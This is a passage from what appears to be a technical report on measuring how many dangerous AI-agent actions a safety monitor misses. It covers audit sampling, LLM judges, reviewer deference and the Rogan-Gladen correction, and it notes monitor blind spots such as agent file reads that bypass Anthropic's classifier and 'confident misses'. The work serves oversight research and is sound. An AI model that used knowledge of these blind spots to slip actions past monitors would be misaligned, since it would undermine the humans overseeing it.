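Suppose the operator ranks the silent cases by combining the monitor's score with another model's, and the 2,000 cases nearest the threshold contain 15 of the 20 misses. If the operator ranked by the monitor's score alone, the nearest 2,000 would contain about 10. The operator labels all 2,000 and a random 1,000 of the other 96,921. There is a 95% chance that the random 1,000 include none of the other five misses. In that case, the operator estimates 15 misses and a hit rate of 84%, which is closer to the truth than any result of the random audit.

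However, the guarantee is weaker. Finding no misses among 1,000 cases is compatible with as many as 291 misses among the 96,921 outside the near-threshold group. Adding the 15 known misses gives 306, so the hit rate could be as low as 21%, compared with 45% for a random audit that finds nothing. The misses that might remain are *confident misses*, events that the monitor scored as clearly harmless, and the operator has moved two thirds of the labels away from them. To restore the 45% bound, the operator would have to label about 3,500 cases outside the near-threshold group as well as the 2,000 inside it.

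The standard error also improves only slightly, from 25 misses to 22. In the other 5% of audits, a confident miss turns up among the 1,000 and counts as 97 misses. Labelling 600 of the near-threshold cases and 2,400 of the rest would bring the standard error down to 15. That split still gives the near-threshold group far more than its share of labels, but labelling every case in the group uses labels that would reduce the error more elsewhere.

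An audit should treat the actions that bypass a monitor as a separate group. In auto mode, file reads and text searches never reach Anthropic's classifier, so an auditor who samples only actions the classifier approved cannot estimate how many dangerous actions bypassed it.

### Inverse-probability weights

The operator can also give each silent case *i* its own chance π*ᵢ* of entering the sample. Each miss in the sample then counts as 1/π*ᵢ* misses:

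*M̂* = Σ 1/π*ᵢ*, summed over the misses in the sample.

*Inverse-probability weighting* counts each miss found in the audit as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A miss with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 misses when it is selected, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is right on average even if the operator chooses the selection chances badly, as long as none is zero.

In *importance sampling*, the operator makes *n* separate draws, and each draw selects case *i* with probability *q*ᵢ. A draw that selects a miss scores 1/*q*ᵢ, any other draw scores zero, and the average score is the estimated number of misses.

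For a given number of labels, the standard error is smallest when each case's probability of being labeled, π*ᵢ*, is proportional to the square root of its chance of being a miss. In the example above, near-threshold cases are 145 times as likely as the others to be misses, so the operator should label them at only 12 times the rate. Concentrating the labels further would make confident misses rarer in the sample and give each one a larger weight.

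The standard error that an operator calculates from the sample does not reveal this danger. If the operator labels the 2,000 near-threshold cases and 1,000 others and finds no confident miss, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, because it treats the unlabelled cases as if they contained no misses. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 291 such misses from the same labels.

Researchers who evaluate classifiers on rare categories have faced the same problem for years. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes a test set with too many harmless pairs to check them all for false alarms. A random subsample could easily have included no false alarms, so the researchers sampled pairs that looked similar, which were the most likely to be false alarms, and reweighted the results.

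*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) covers tasks in which the rare class makes up at most one case in a million. Its method updates the sampling probabilities as labels arrive, so it depends less on a good initial guess about where the errors are.

### Combining groups and weights

An operator can combine both methods by dividing the cases into groups and sampling the more suspicious cases within each group at a higher rate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this combination for classifiers already in use. They estimated the overall error rate, counting misses and false alarms together, and divided the labels among the groups in proportion to their size. They say the best split usually can't be found in practice because that would take many labels in each group.

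They compared each method with simple random sampling on six datasets. A relative efficiency of 9 means that the average squared error is a ninth of what random sampling gives with the same number of labels, so random sampling would need about nine times as many labels to match it. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Labels | Importance sampling | Stratified importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
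| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Proprietary | 500 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Digits | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 750 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Proprietary | 2,500 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The combination did worse than importance sampling alone in the last three rows, though only the difference on Digits is larger than chance would easily explain. On MNIST, most of the ninefold gain comes from importance sampling, because stratification alone did no better than random sampling (0.95). On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the errors, but adding stratification made the combination better than random sampling.

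Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also show that the combination beats stratified sampling if the weights reduce the variance within the groups on average, even if they increase it in some. It beats importance sampling if removing the variation between groups reduces the variance more than sending extra labels to groups with many errors would. This second condition matters a great deal when misses are rare. In the running example, proportional allocation would give the near-threshold group only about 61 of 3,000 labels. If the scores carried no further information within each group, the standard error would stay at 25 misses, compared with 15 for importance sampling.

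The paper's formula for this condition predicts that the combination does at least as well as importance sampling even here, so the formula appears to contain an error. It equates the average weighted result in a group with the group's error rate, which is correct only if importance sampling gives each group its proportional share of the labels.

The large gains may not carry over to estimating misses. The lowest error rate in the six datasets was 0.44%, about 22 times the share of misses among the silent cases in the running example. The published comparison also shows selected configurations from a larger grid, and an operator would have to choose one before knowing which worked best.

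### A sampling system in daily use

Pinterest measures every day what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it chooses the posts to label. A post with *C* views and a risk score *s* from the company's safety models gets the weight

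*w* = *C*^ν · (*s*^γ + ε).

The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect the choice, and the company uses 1 for both. The small constant ε keeps posts with very low scores in the sample, and a post without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median. If *q*ᵢ is a post's share of the total weight and *Y*ᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

[Σ *C*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ] / [Σ *C*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ], summed over the sampled posts.

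The system uses the risk score only to select posts, which a language model then labels. In production, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation with a severely degraded score, the interval became 63% wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

In a simulation with 10,000 labels, making the sampling depend more heavily on risk narrowed the interval at first, then widened it. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the interval 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 made it about 15% narrower again. At 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, which is wider than with no risk score. This happened because very few low-scoring violations entered the sample, and each one that did had a very large weight.

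To catch this, the company tracks the *effective sample size*, (Σ*a*ᵢ)²/Σ*a*ᵢ², where *a*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ is the weight of a sampled post in the estimate. It equals the number of labels when all weights are the same and shrinks as a few come to dominate. In the simulation, it was 8% of the number of labels at γ = 2 and about 1% at γ = 4. A low value is a warning sign but doesn't measure precision, since the interval was narrower at γ = 2 than at γ = 1. Dobi and colleagues therefore advise piloting both γ = 0 and γ = 1, then using the smallest γ that produces enough violations.

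The same design could estimate misses if *Y*ᵢ marked silent events instead of policy violations. One sample could also give a separate estimate for each kind of command, just as Pinterest breaks its figures down by country or by part of the site. But the company's typical budgets are 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, which is affordable because a language model does the labelling. (Its mistakes need a correction of their own.)

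### Extrapolating from the escalated cases

An operator could try to estimate misses without labelling any silent cases, by assuming a shape for the score distributions. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) mentions earlier work that fitted bell curves to the scores of events and other cases. In the running example, the monitor gave a rating of 5 to 53 events and a 4 to another 27. The false-alarm rate is 0.1% at a cut-off of 5 and 1% at a cut-off of 4, and the operator knows both rates almost exactly from following up the escalations. If both curves have the same width, these figures fit only a total of about 100 events. Since 80 were escalated, about 20 were missed.

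The estimate depends on the assumption of equal widths. The monitor with a z-ROC slope of 0.6, described earlier, also misses 20 events in 100 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it catches 65 at the stricter cut-off. An operator who assumed equal widths would infer about 86 events in total, and therefore only 6 misses instead of 20. The escalated cases alone can't correct this mistake, because two cut-offs provide just enough data to estimate the total and d′, but not the slope as well. More cut-offs would help, but the estimate would still depend on the shape of the curve in a region where the operator has no labels.

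### Adding a model's labels to a few true ones

Language models can label every silent case cheaply but make mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* combines their labels with a small random sample of true ones. The estimated share of events is

(average model label over all cases) + (average of true label minus model label in the sample).

If the model flags too many cases, the second term is negative and corrects the excess. The estimate is right on average, however good or bad the model is. A tuned version multiplies the model's labels by a factor λ in both terms, so a poor model has little influence.

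Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that the tuned method reduces the number of true labels needed by about R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the true ones. An R² of 0.5 halves the number. For yes-or-no labels they calculate R² from the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. When events are rare, their formula reduces to a simple product:

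R² ≈ hit rate × share of the model's flags that are events.

Suppose a checking model labels all the silent cases in the running example and flags 16 of the 20 misses. Its usefulness depends on how few harmless cases it flags:

| Checking model's false-alarm rate | Cases it flags | Reduction in true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,005 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 115 | 11% |
| 0.01% | 26 | 49% |

If half of the cases were events, even the model in the top row would save 65% of the labels. When events are rare, most of its flags are false alarms, and it saves almost no labels. In that case, the untuned method would need about 49 times as many true labels as a plain random audit to reach the same precision, because every false alarm in the sample adds noise to the correction.

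*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with yes-or-no labels, no other standard estimator is more precise than the tuned version in large samples. In the paper's simulations, the tuned version's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the untuned method's. The simulations covered only base rates between 10% and 90%, so these figures are weak evidence about an audit where the expected number of misses is below one.

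The operator can get more from the checking model by using it to choose which cases to label. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the model flags 115 cases, and labelling all of them finds 16 misses. The other 2,885 labels can go to a random sample of the unflagged cases. This lowers the standard error from 25 misses to about 12, whereas prediction-powered inference with 3,000 random labels would lower it only to 24. However, it does not improve the guarantee on the hit rate, which could still be as low as 40% if the random sample contains no misses.

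Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, use a model both to choose which cases to label and to predict the missing labels. They choose one case at a time from all the unlabelled ones, favouring those with uncertain predictions, and update the model with each new label. To correct for errors in the predictions, they weight each new label by the inverse of the case's chance of being chosen. Across eight datasets, this was nearly always more efficient than an earlier method that had to accept or skip cases in a fixed order, but simpler methods, including uniform sampling, sometimes did better.

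Favouring uncertain cases in an audit risks overlooking confident misses, which are events the model confidently rated unlikely. Wu and colleagues score uncertainty as twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's probability of an event, so a case at 50% scores 1 and a case at 0.1% scores 0.002. They also give every case some chance of selection regardless of its score, which is mainly how confident misses would enter the sample.

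### Comparing what two detectors catch

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch carry marks. The same *capture–recapture* method can estimate the number of events. If one detector catches *n*₁ events, another catches *n*₂, and *b* events are in both sets, the estimated total is

*N̂* = *n*₁*n*₂/*b*.

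Suppose another detector also checks all 100,000 commands and catches 60 events, of which the monitor had caught 48. If the two make their errors independently, the monitor's hit rate on those 60 should match its hit rate on all events. That rate is 48/60, or 80%, which implies 100 events in total. If the second detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the operator only has to label the 111 silent cases that the second detector flags, 12 of which are misses. The estimated total has a standard error of about 4 events, far smaller than a random audit with 3,000 labels would give.

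The method's weak point is its assumption that the two detectors are independent. Suppose that 50 of the 100 events are blatant and 50 are subtle. Both detectors catch all the blatant events, the monitor catches 30 subtle ones, and the other detector catches 10. The totals are still 80 and 60, but if the detectors are independent on the subtle events, the overlap is now 56. The estimated total falls to 86 events, and the monitor's hit rate appears to be 93% instead of 80%. Estimating the two kinds separately would give the correct 50 of each, but the operator would need to know which events were blatant and which were subtle.

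Anthropic's experiment with paid testers shows how capture–recapture can underestimate misses. Every planted command was dangerous, so the true total is known. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143, and both blocked 137 of the same commands. From these counts, capture–recapture would estimate that there were 978 dangerous commands and that the classifier missed 41, when it actually missed 116. The estimate is only about a third of the true number because the testers and the classifier tended to overlook the same commands.

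Detectors of different kinds are more likely to make independent errors, but complaints can't serve as the second detector if the first one stops the action. Nobody has a reason to complain about a deletion that was blocked, for example, so the two detectors would never catch the same event. Even with two suitable detectors, the estimate omits events that neither could ever catch. A random audit is as likely to select such an event as any other silent case.

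## How reviewer errors distort the estimates

An audit works only if the reviewer labels the silent cases correctly, which we have taken for granted so far. Suppose instead that one reviewer labels all 100,000 cases in the running example, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| | Real events labelled as events | Harmless cases labelled as events | Total labelled as events |
|---|---|---|---|
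| Escalated cases | 72 of 80 | 10 of 999 | 82 |
| Silent cases | 18 of 20 | 989 of 98,901 | 1,007 |

Judged by these labels, the monitor appears to have missed 1,007 events, when it really missed 20. Its hit rate appears to be 82/1,089, or 7.5%, instead of the true 80%.

The reviewer's false alarms can distort the estimates far more than overlooked events, because only about one silent case in 4,900 is an event. Overlooking events can remove at most 20 misses from the count, but each percentage point in the false-alarm rate adds 989. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest's estimates of how often users see forbidden content. If 0.1% of views are of forbidden content and the labeller has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the measured share is 90% too high. A labeller who overlooked half of the violations but raised no false alarms would make it 50% too low.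 Pinterest therefore adjusts its labelling instructions to keep false alarms as low as possible while maintaining a minimum hit rate.

Reviewer errors still distort the estimate when only a sample of cases is audited. A random audit of 3,000 silent cases would produce about 30 false misses and, on average, fewer than one real one. Weighting can increase the distortion. In the stratified audit described earlier, each of the 1,000 sampled cases far from the threshold represented 97 cases, so one false miss there would add 97 misses to the estimate.

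The apparent hit rate is a weighted average of the monitor's two real rates. If *v* is the share of labelled events that are real, and the reviewer's errors do not depend on the monitor's verdict, then

apparent hit rate = *v*·*h* + (1 − *v*)·*f*.

*v* is 90/1,089, or 8.3%. The other 91.7% of the "events" are harmless cases, and the monitor correctly leaves 99% of those unescalated. This lowers the apparent hit rate, while the apparent false-alarm rate stays at about 1%. As a result, the apparent d′ is 0.89 instead of 3.17 and the apparent *c* is 1.88 instead of 0.74, so the monitor looks both insensitive and very reluctant to escalate. An operator who then lowered the threshold to *c* = 0 would raise the real hit rate to 94%, but the apparent hit rate would be 13%.

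### Reviewers who know the monitor's verdict

A reviewer who can see that the monitor let a command through may take that as a sign that the command is harmless. Suppose the monitor escalates 80 of 100 harmful events, and the reviewer recognises 90% of the escalated events but only 50% of the silent ones, with no false alarms. The reviewer then labels 72 hits and 10 misses, so the monitor's hit rate appears to be 88% instead of 80%. This overestimate grows as the reviewer relies more on the monitor's decisions, and a reviewer who always agreed with the monitor would find no errors.

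Medical experiments have found large effects of this kind. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung-cancer detection on chest X-rays, found that radiologists had a miss rate of 2.7% without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, depending on how the study presented the AI's results. If a reviewer missed 2.7% of the events the monitor escalated and 20.7% to 33.0% of the silent events, the monitor's hit rate would appear to be 83% to 85%.

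*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% when the suggestion was correct to 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced ones, it fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were simulated and probably wrong more often than a working product's would be, so these figures do not predict clinical performance.

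Alarms can also lead reviewers to see events that are not there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. Inexperienced readers called these wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. In the running example, a reviewer who accepted even a tenth of the monitor's false alarms as real would add 100 false hits. Combined with the trust in silence described above, this would raise the apparent hit rate to 94.5% and lower the apparent unnecessary share from 92.6% to 84%.

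Reviewers do not always defer to a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI as if it was a human. An operator therefore can't correct for deference by subtracting a standard amount.

### When errors cancel

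The table compares the patterns so far. The apparent false-alarm rate is between 0.9% and 1.01% in every row, so nearly all the differences in d′ and *c* come from the apparent hit rate.

| The reviewer's errors | Labelled hits | Labelled misses | Apparent hit rate | Apparent d′ | Apparent *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% | 3.17 | 0.74 |
| Overlooks 10% of all events | 72 | 18 | 80% | 3.17 | 0.74 |
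| Overlooks 10% of all events, 1% false alarms | 82 | 1,007 | 7.5% | 0.89 | 1.88 |
| Overlooks 10% of escalated and 50% of silent events | 72 | 10 | 88% | 3.49 | 0.58 |
| The same, and accepts 10% of the monitor's false alarms | 172 | 10 | 94.5% | 3.96 | 0.38 |

If the reviewer overlooks the same share of hits and misses, as in the second row, the estimated hit rate is not distorted. The reviewer finds only 90 of the 100 events, but the ratio of hits to misses is still four to one.

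False alarms and overlooked events can also offset each other within one group of cases. With *h*ᵣ for the reviewer's hit rate and *f*ᵣ for the reviewer's false-alarm rate, the number of labelled events is right when the true share of events equals

*f*ᵣ/(1 − *h*ᵣ + *f*ᵣ).

If a reviewer labels 90% of events and 1% of non-events as events, the two kinds of error cancel when events make up 9.1% of cases. The share among escalated cases is close to that, at 7.4%. The reviewer misses 8 of the 80 events there and wrongly labels about 10 other cases as events, which gives a total of 82. The apparent unnecessary share is therefore 92.4% instead of 92.6%. Among the silent cases, where events make up only 0.02%, the same reviewer overstates the number of events by a factor of 50, so the labels can't be used to estimate that rate.

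Deference and false alarms can offset each other by chance. If the deferential reviewer in the fourth row also mislabelled one harmless silent case in 12,000, there would be 8 false misses, and the apparent hit rate would be 80%. This is the correct rate, but the match would not show that the labels were accurate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An operator who knows the reviewer's error rates can correct the count. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let *u* be the true share of silent cases that are misses, and *m* the share that the reviewer labels as misses. The reviewer labels a share *h*ᵣ of the real misses and a share *f*ᵣ of all the other silent cases, so

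*m* = *h*ᵣ*u* + *f*ᵣ(1 − *u*) = *f*ᵣ + (*h*ᵣ − *f*ᵣ)*u*.

Solving for *u* gives

*u* = (*m* − *f*ᵣ)/(*h*ᵣ − *f*ᵣ).

The numerator removes the false labels, and the denominator scales up the rest to account for events the reviewer missed. If *h*ᵣ equals *f*ᵣ, the denominator is zero and the formula fails. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the labels then carry no information, because harmless cases and real events are equally likely to be labelled as events.

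Multiplying *u* by the 98,921 silent cases gives the number of misses. The result depends heavily on what the operator believes the reviewer's false-alarm rate to be:

| Assumed *f*ᵣ | False labels subtracted from 1,007 | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 890 | 131 |
| 1.0% | 989 | 20 |
| 1.1% | 1,088 | −91 |

With the true rate of 1%, the correction recovers the 20 misses. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in that rate changes the estimate by 111 misses and can turn it negative. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020), a letter about COVID-19 antibody surveys, lists negative estimates as one of the method's two main faults. The other is that the method treats the test's error rates as certain when they are estimates.

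Even an operator who knew *f*ᵣ exactly would rarely get 20, because the number of false labels varies by chance. That number averages 989 with a standard deviation of 31, so the corrected estimate has a standard error of 35 misses and would be negative nearly 30% of the time. A random audit of 3,000 silent cases with correct labels has a standard error of 25 misses, so it would give a more precise estimate than this reviewer's labels for all 98,921.

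In practice the operator has to estimate *h*ᵣ and *f*ᵣ from a *calibration set*, a collection of cases with known truth that the reviewer has labelled. The variance of the corrected share is then approximately

[Var(*m*) + *u*²·Var(*h*ᵣ) + (1 − *u*)²·Var(*f*ᵣ)]/(*h*ᵣ − *f*ᵣ)².

When misses are rare, *u*² is tiny and (1 − *u*)² is almost 1, so uncertainty about *f*ᵣ affects the estimate far more than uncertainty about *h*ᵣ. With a calibration set of 100 events and 1,000 harmless cases, uncertainty about the hit rate adds less than one miss to the standard error, while uncertainty about the false-alarm rate adds 350. Dobi and colleagues therefore choose the size of their calibration sets by the number of harmless cases.

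The operator would have to know *f*ᵣ to within 0.009 percentage points to estimate the misses to within 10, which would place the monitor's hit rate between 73% and 89%. Measuring a rate of 1% that precisely requires about 4.7 million harmless cases with known labels, 47 times the number of cases in the whole stream. Even then, the number of false labels would still vary by chance. No realistic calibration set makes the correction useful for a reviewer with this false-alarm rate.

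Pinterest reports uncorrected figures unless the labeller's false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share of violations, or bias could pass for a real trend. This is a sensible test of whether raw figures are good enough. Among the silent cases in the running example, they would pass only if the reviewer mislabelled no more than about one harmless case in 50,000. But the correction is least reliable for the operators who need it most, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves mostly noise.

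### Language models as reviewers

The correction has attracted new interest because language models now do much of the labelling (*LLM-as-a-judge*). They make the work cheap but still need calibration. On expert-labelled cases for one Pinterest policy, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had a false-alarm rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single trained human reviewer, so the human's rate was at least 2.7%. These cases may have been harder than ordinary content. The two models' detection rates were also lower than the human's, by 8 and 14 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate was 4 points higher and its false-alarm rate 3.3 points higher. Much of the variation seems to reflect a difference in criterion. For counting rare events, the models with fewer false alarms would be the better choice, even though they miss more violations.

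Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction with an interval that accounts for the limited size of both the test set and the calibration set. They mainly use it to estimate the share of an AI's answers that are correct. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones will overstate that share when it is below 75% and understate it when it is above. In simulations that used such a judge with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, their 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time at every level of accuracy. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained it, except when the true share was near 75%, where the judge's errors cancel.

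They also work out how to divide a calibration set between the two kinds of case. For the silent cases in the running example, their rule gives about 31 harmless cases per event, while the best ratio under the variance formula is about 1,600 to one. The ratios differ because the rule uses the share of cases the judge flags in place of the true share of events, and here the flagged share is 50 times too high. The difference hardly affects precision, because harmless cases make up at least 97% of the set either way.

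The people who label the calibration set could instead label a random sample of the test cases, which would make the judge unnecessary. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which using a judge gives a more precise estimate than this for the same number of human labels. In one comparison on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, none of the seven judges they tested met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. Among the silent cases in the running example, a judge with a hit rate of 90% would meet it only if its false-alarm rate were below about one in 7,000.

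In a study of noisy LLM judges, Chen and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which adjusts a model's labels using a random sample of true ones. They proved that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen estimate has the larger variance unless the judge is perfect. They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rival models, using a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned prediction-powered method and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

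The two papers recommend different methods because they make different assumptions. The proof by Chen and colleagues requires the calibration cases to be a random sample of the cases in question. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered estimates become biased if events are more common in the calibration set than in the test set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate avoids this bias as long as the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both sets. An operator can therefore use it with an old calibration set, or with a new one that has extra events added.

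An operator who can draw a random sample, however, has little reason to use Rogan–Gladen on rare misses. Suppose the reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate has labelled every silent case, and the operator has correct labels for a random 3,000 of them. Using the 3,000 to estimate the reviewer's false-alarm rate and then correcting the reviewer's count gives a standard error of about 205 misses, even if the operator already knows the hit rate. Counting the misses among the 3,000 and scaling up gives a standard error of 25.

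### One calibration set for two systems

Reusing a calibration set to compare two systems is risky because a judge's error rates can depend on which system's answers it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem and measures the judge's quality by Youden's *J*, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by *J*, so any mismatch between the calibration set and the answers being judged has a larger effect when the judge is weak.

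Fiedler had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. These are the estimates of that difference with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
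| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate calibration | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Shared calibration made the raw result worse and favored the wrong model with high confidence. Separate calibration removed that false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. The tuned prediction-powered method got the direction of the difference right, but its interval still missed the true value. The judge's *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's was a warning sign.

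The problem was harder to detect in mathematics, where the judge's *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system, the difference in *J* and intervals for both, and making weaker claims when these values are poor. He does not treat good values as proof that a comparison is sound.

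When events are rare, even a high *J* does little to ensure an accurate correction. The reviewer in the running example has a *J* of 0.89, far higher than that of any judge in Fiedler's tests, and the correction still fails. If that reviewer's false-alarm rate were 1.0% on one monitor's silent cases and 1.1% on another's, a shared calibration would overestimate the second monitor's misses by 111.

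An operator can avoid much of this distortion by running both monitors on the same stream and labelling only the cases on which they disagree. The difference in misses between the monitors depends only on those cases. If each monitor escalates 1,079 cases, they can disagree on at most 2,158, and a reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate would mislabel about 20 cases instead of about 1,000. The false labels will also largely cancel if the reviewer does not know which monitor escalated each case.

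### A judge that finds no defects

The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot recover missed cases when the reviewer flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model judges each test conversation, and an automatic gate passes or fails it. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. When *m* is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero if the gate never raises false alarms and negative if it does, whatever the gate's hit rate.

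A count of zero can limit the estimated number of defects if the detector is known to work. If it catches 20% of defective conversations, zero failures in 100 conversations would imply, by the rule of three, that at most about 15% were defective. But estimating the hit rate requires human labels, and in this batch the gate had caught none of the known defects, so its count of zero put no limit on the number of defects.

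The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed none of them. The gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, gives no response or breaks a hard-coded check. It does not use the judge's scores, so no change of threshold could have made it catch these conversations. Of the 125 notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice.

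Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge usually notices the defects but the system mishandles its notes. The evidence for the second claim is strong, but the first is uncertain because nobody compared the 125 notes with human labels. In a separate check, two people who could not see the judge's output flagged 15 and 9 of 80 conversations, and 16 (20%) between them. If that rate is typical, most of the 57% of conversations on which the judge writes notes are ones that neither person would flag. Connecting the notes to the gate, which now has a hit rate of zero, might then produce a very high false-alarm rate.

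The "one in five" in the title comes from other batches, including one where the system caught 2 of 9 recurring problems. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate with a hit rate of about 20% failed 10% of conversations, the true share of defective conversations could be 29% to 56%. They present this as a rough illustration because they did not measure the false-alarm rate and their hit rate counts types of problem, not conversations.

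### Blind review

The simplest way to reduce reviewers' deference to the monitor is to hide its verdict. Reviewers should also get escalated and silent cases in one shuffled queue. If the queues are separate, reviewers will soon learn that one contains events and the other almost none, and they may apply a stricter criterion to the second. In the running example, an operator could mix the 1,079 escalated cases with 3,000 randomly chosen silent ones. Blind labels for the escalated cases require 1,079 extra reviews, because the people who first handled those cases knew the monitor had escalated them. Someone also has to remove traces of the verdict, such as a notice to the agent that its command was blocked.

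Blind review cannot help if the events that the monitor missed are also harder for people to judge, as they were in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. An analyst who took the testers' decisions as the truth would count 137 hits and 6 misses and estimate the classifier's hit rate at 96%, when it was 89%.

### A second look at every claimed miss

Re-reviewing the claimed misses removes most of the false labels at little cost. Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates checks everything that the first labelled as an event, a third checks whatever the second confirms, and all their errors are independent:

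| Labels required to count as an event | Hits | Misses | Apparent hit rate | Extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 82 | 1,007 | 7.5% | – |
| Two | 65 | 26 | 71% | 1,089 |
| Three | 58 | 15 | 80% | 1,180 |

With three labels, reviewers find only 73 of the 100 events, but they lose hits and misses in the same proportion. The extra labels require about 1,200 reviews on top of the first 100,000. The same procedure would work on a sample large enough to contain some misses.

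The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the two reviewers making independent errors. If the second reviewer repeated one in ten of the first reviewer's false labels instead of one in a hundred, 115 claimed misses would remain after the second review, and the apparent hit rate would be 36%. A second language model may be a poor choice for this role. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found that AI reviewers of scientific papers had a 21% overlap in the points they raised, compared with 3% for human reviewers.

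The operator should re-review claimed hits as well as claimed misses. Re-reviewing only the misses can only lower their number, which raises the monitor's apparent hit rate. In the running example, the hits would stay at 82 while the misses fell to 26 after one extra round and 15 after two, giving apparent hit rates of 76% and 85%. In another batch, Zhang and colleagues had a second reviewer try to refute each suspected defect. Of 147 suspected defects, 85 were confirmed and 22 were explicitly refuted. Such a reviewer removes false labels but may also reject real misses.

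Medical researchers call the one-sided version *discrepant analysis*, in which they retest only the samples on which a new test disagrees with the reference. In *Field suitability and diagnostic accuracy of the Biocentric® open real-time PCR platform*, an evaluation of an HIV test, more experienced technologists retested 15 samples that had disagreed at one threshold, and 10 then agreed. The estimated hit rate and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) both rose. The retests may have corrected real mistakes, but samples that already agreed were not retested, so none of them could become disagreements. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers left the original results unchanged because the third test could also be wrong.

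### Calibrating on hard harmless cases

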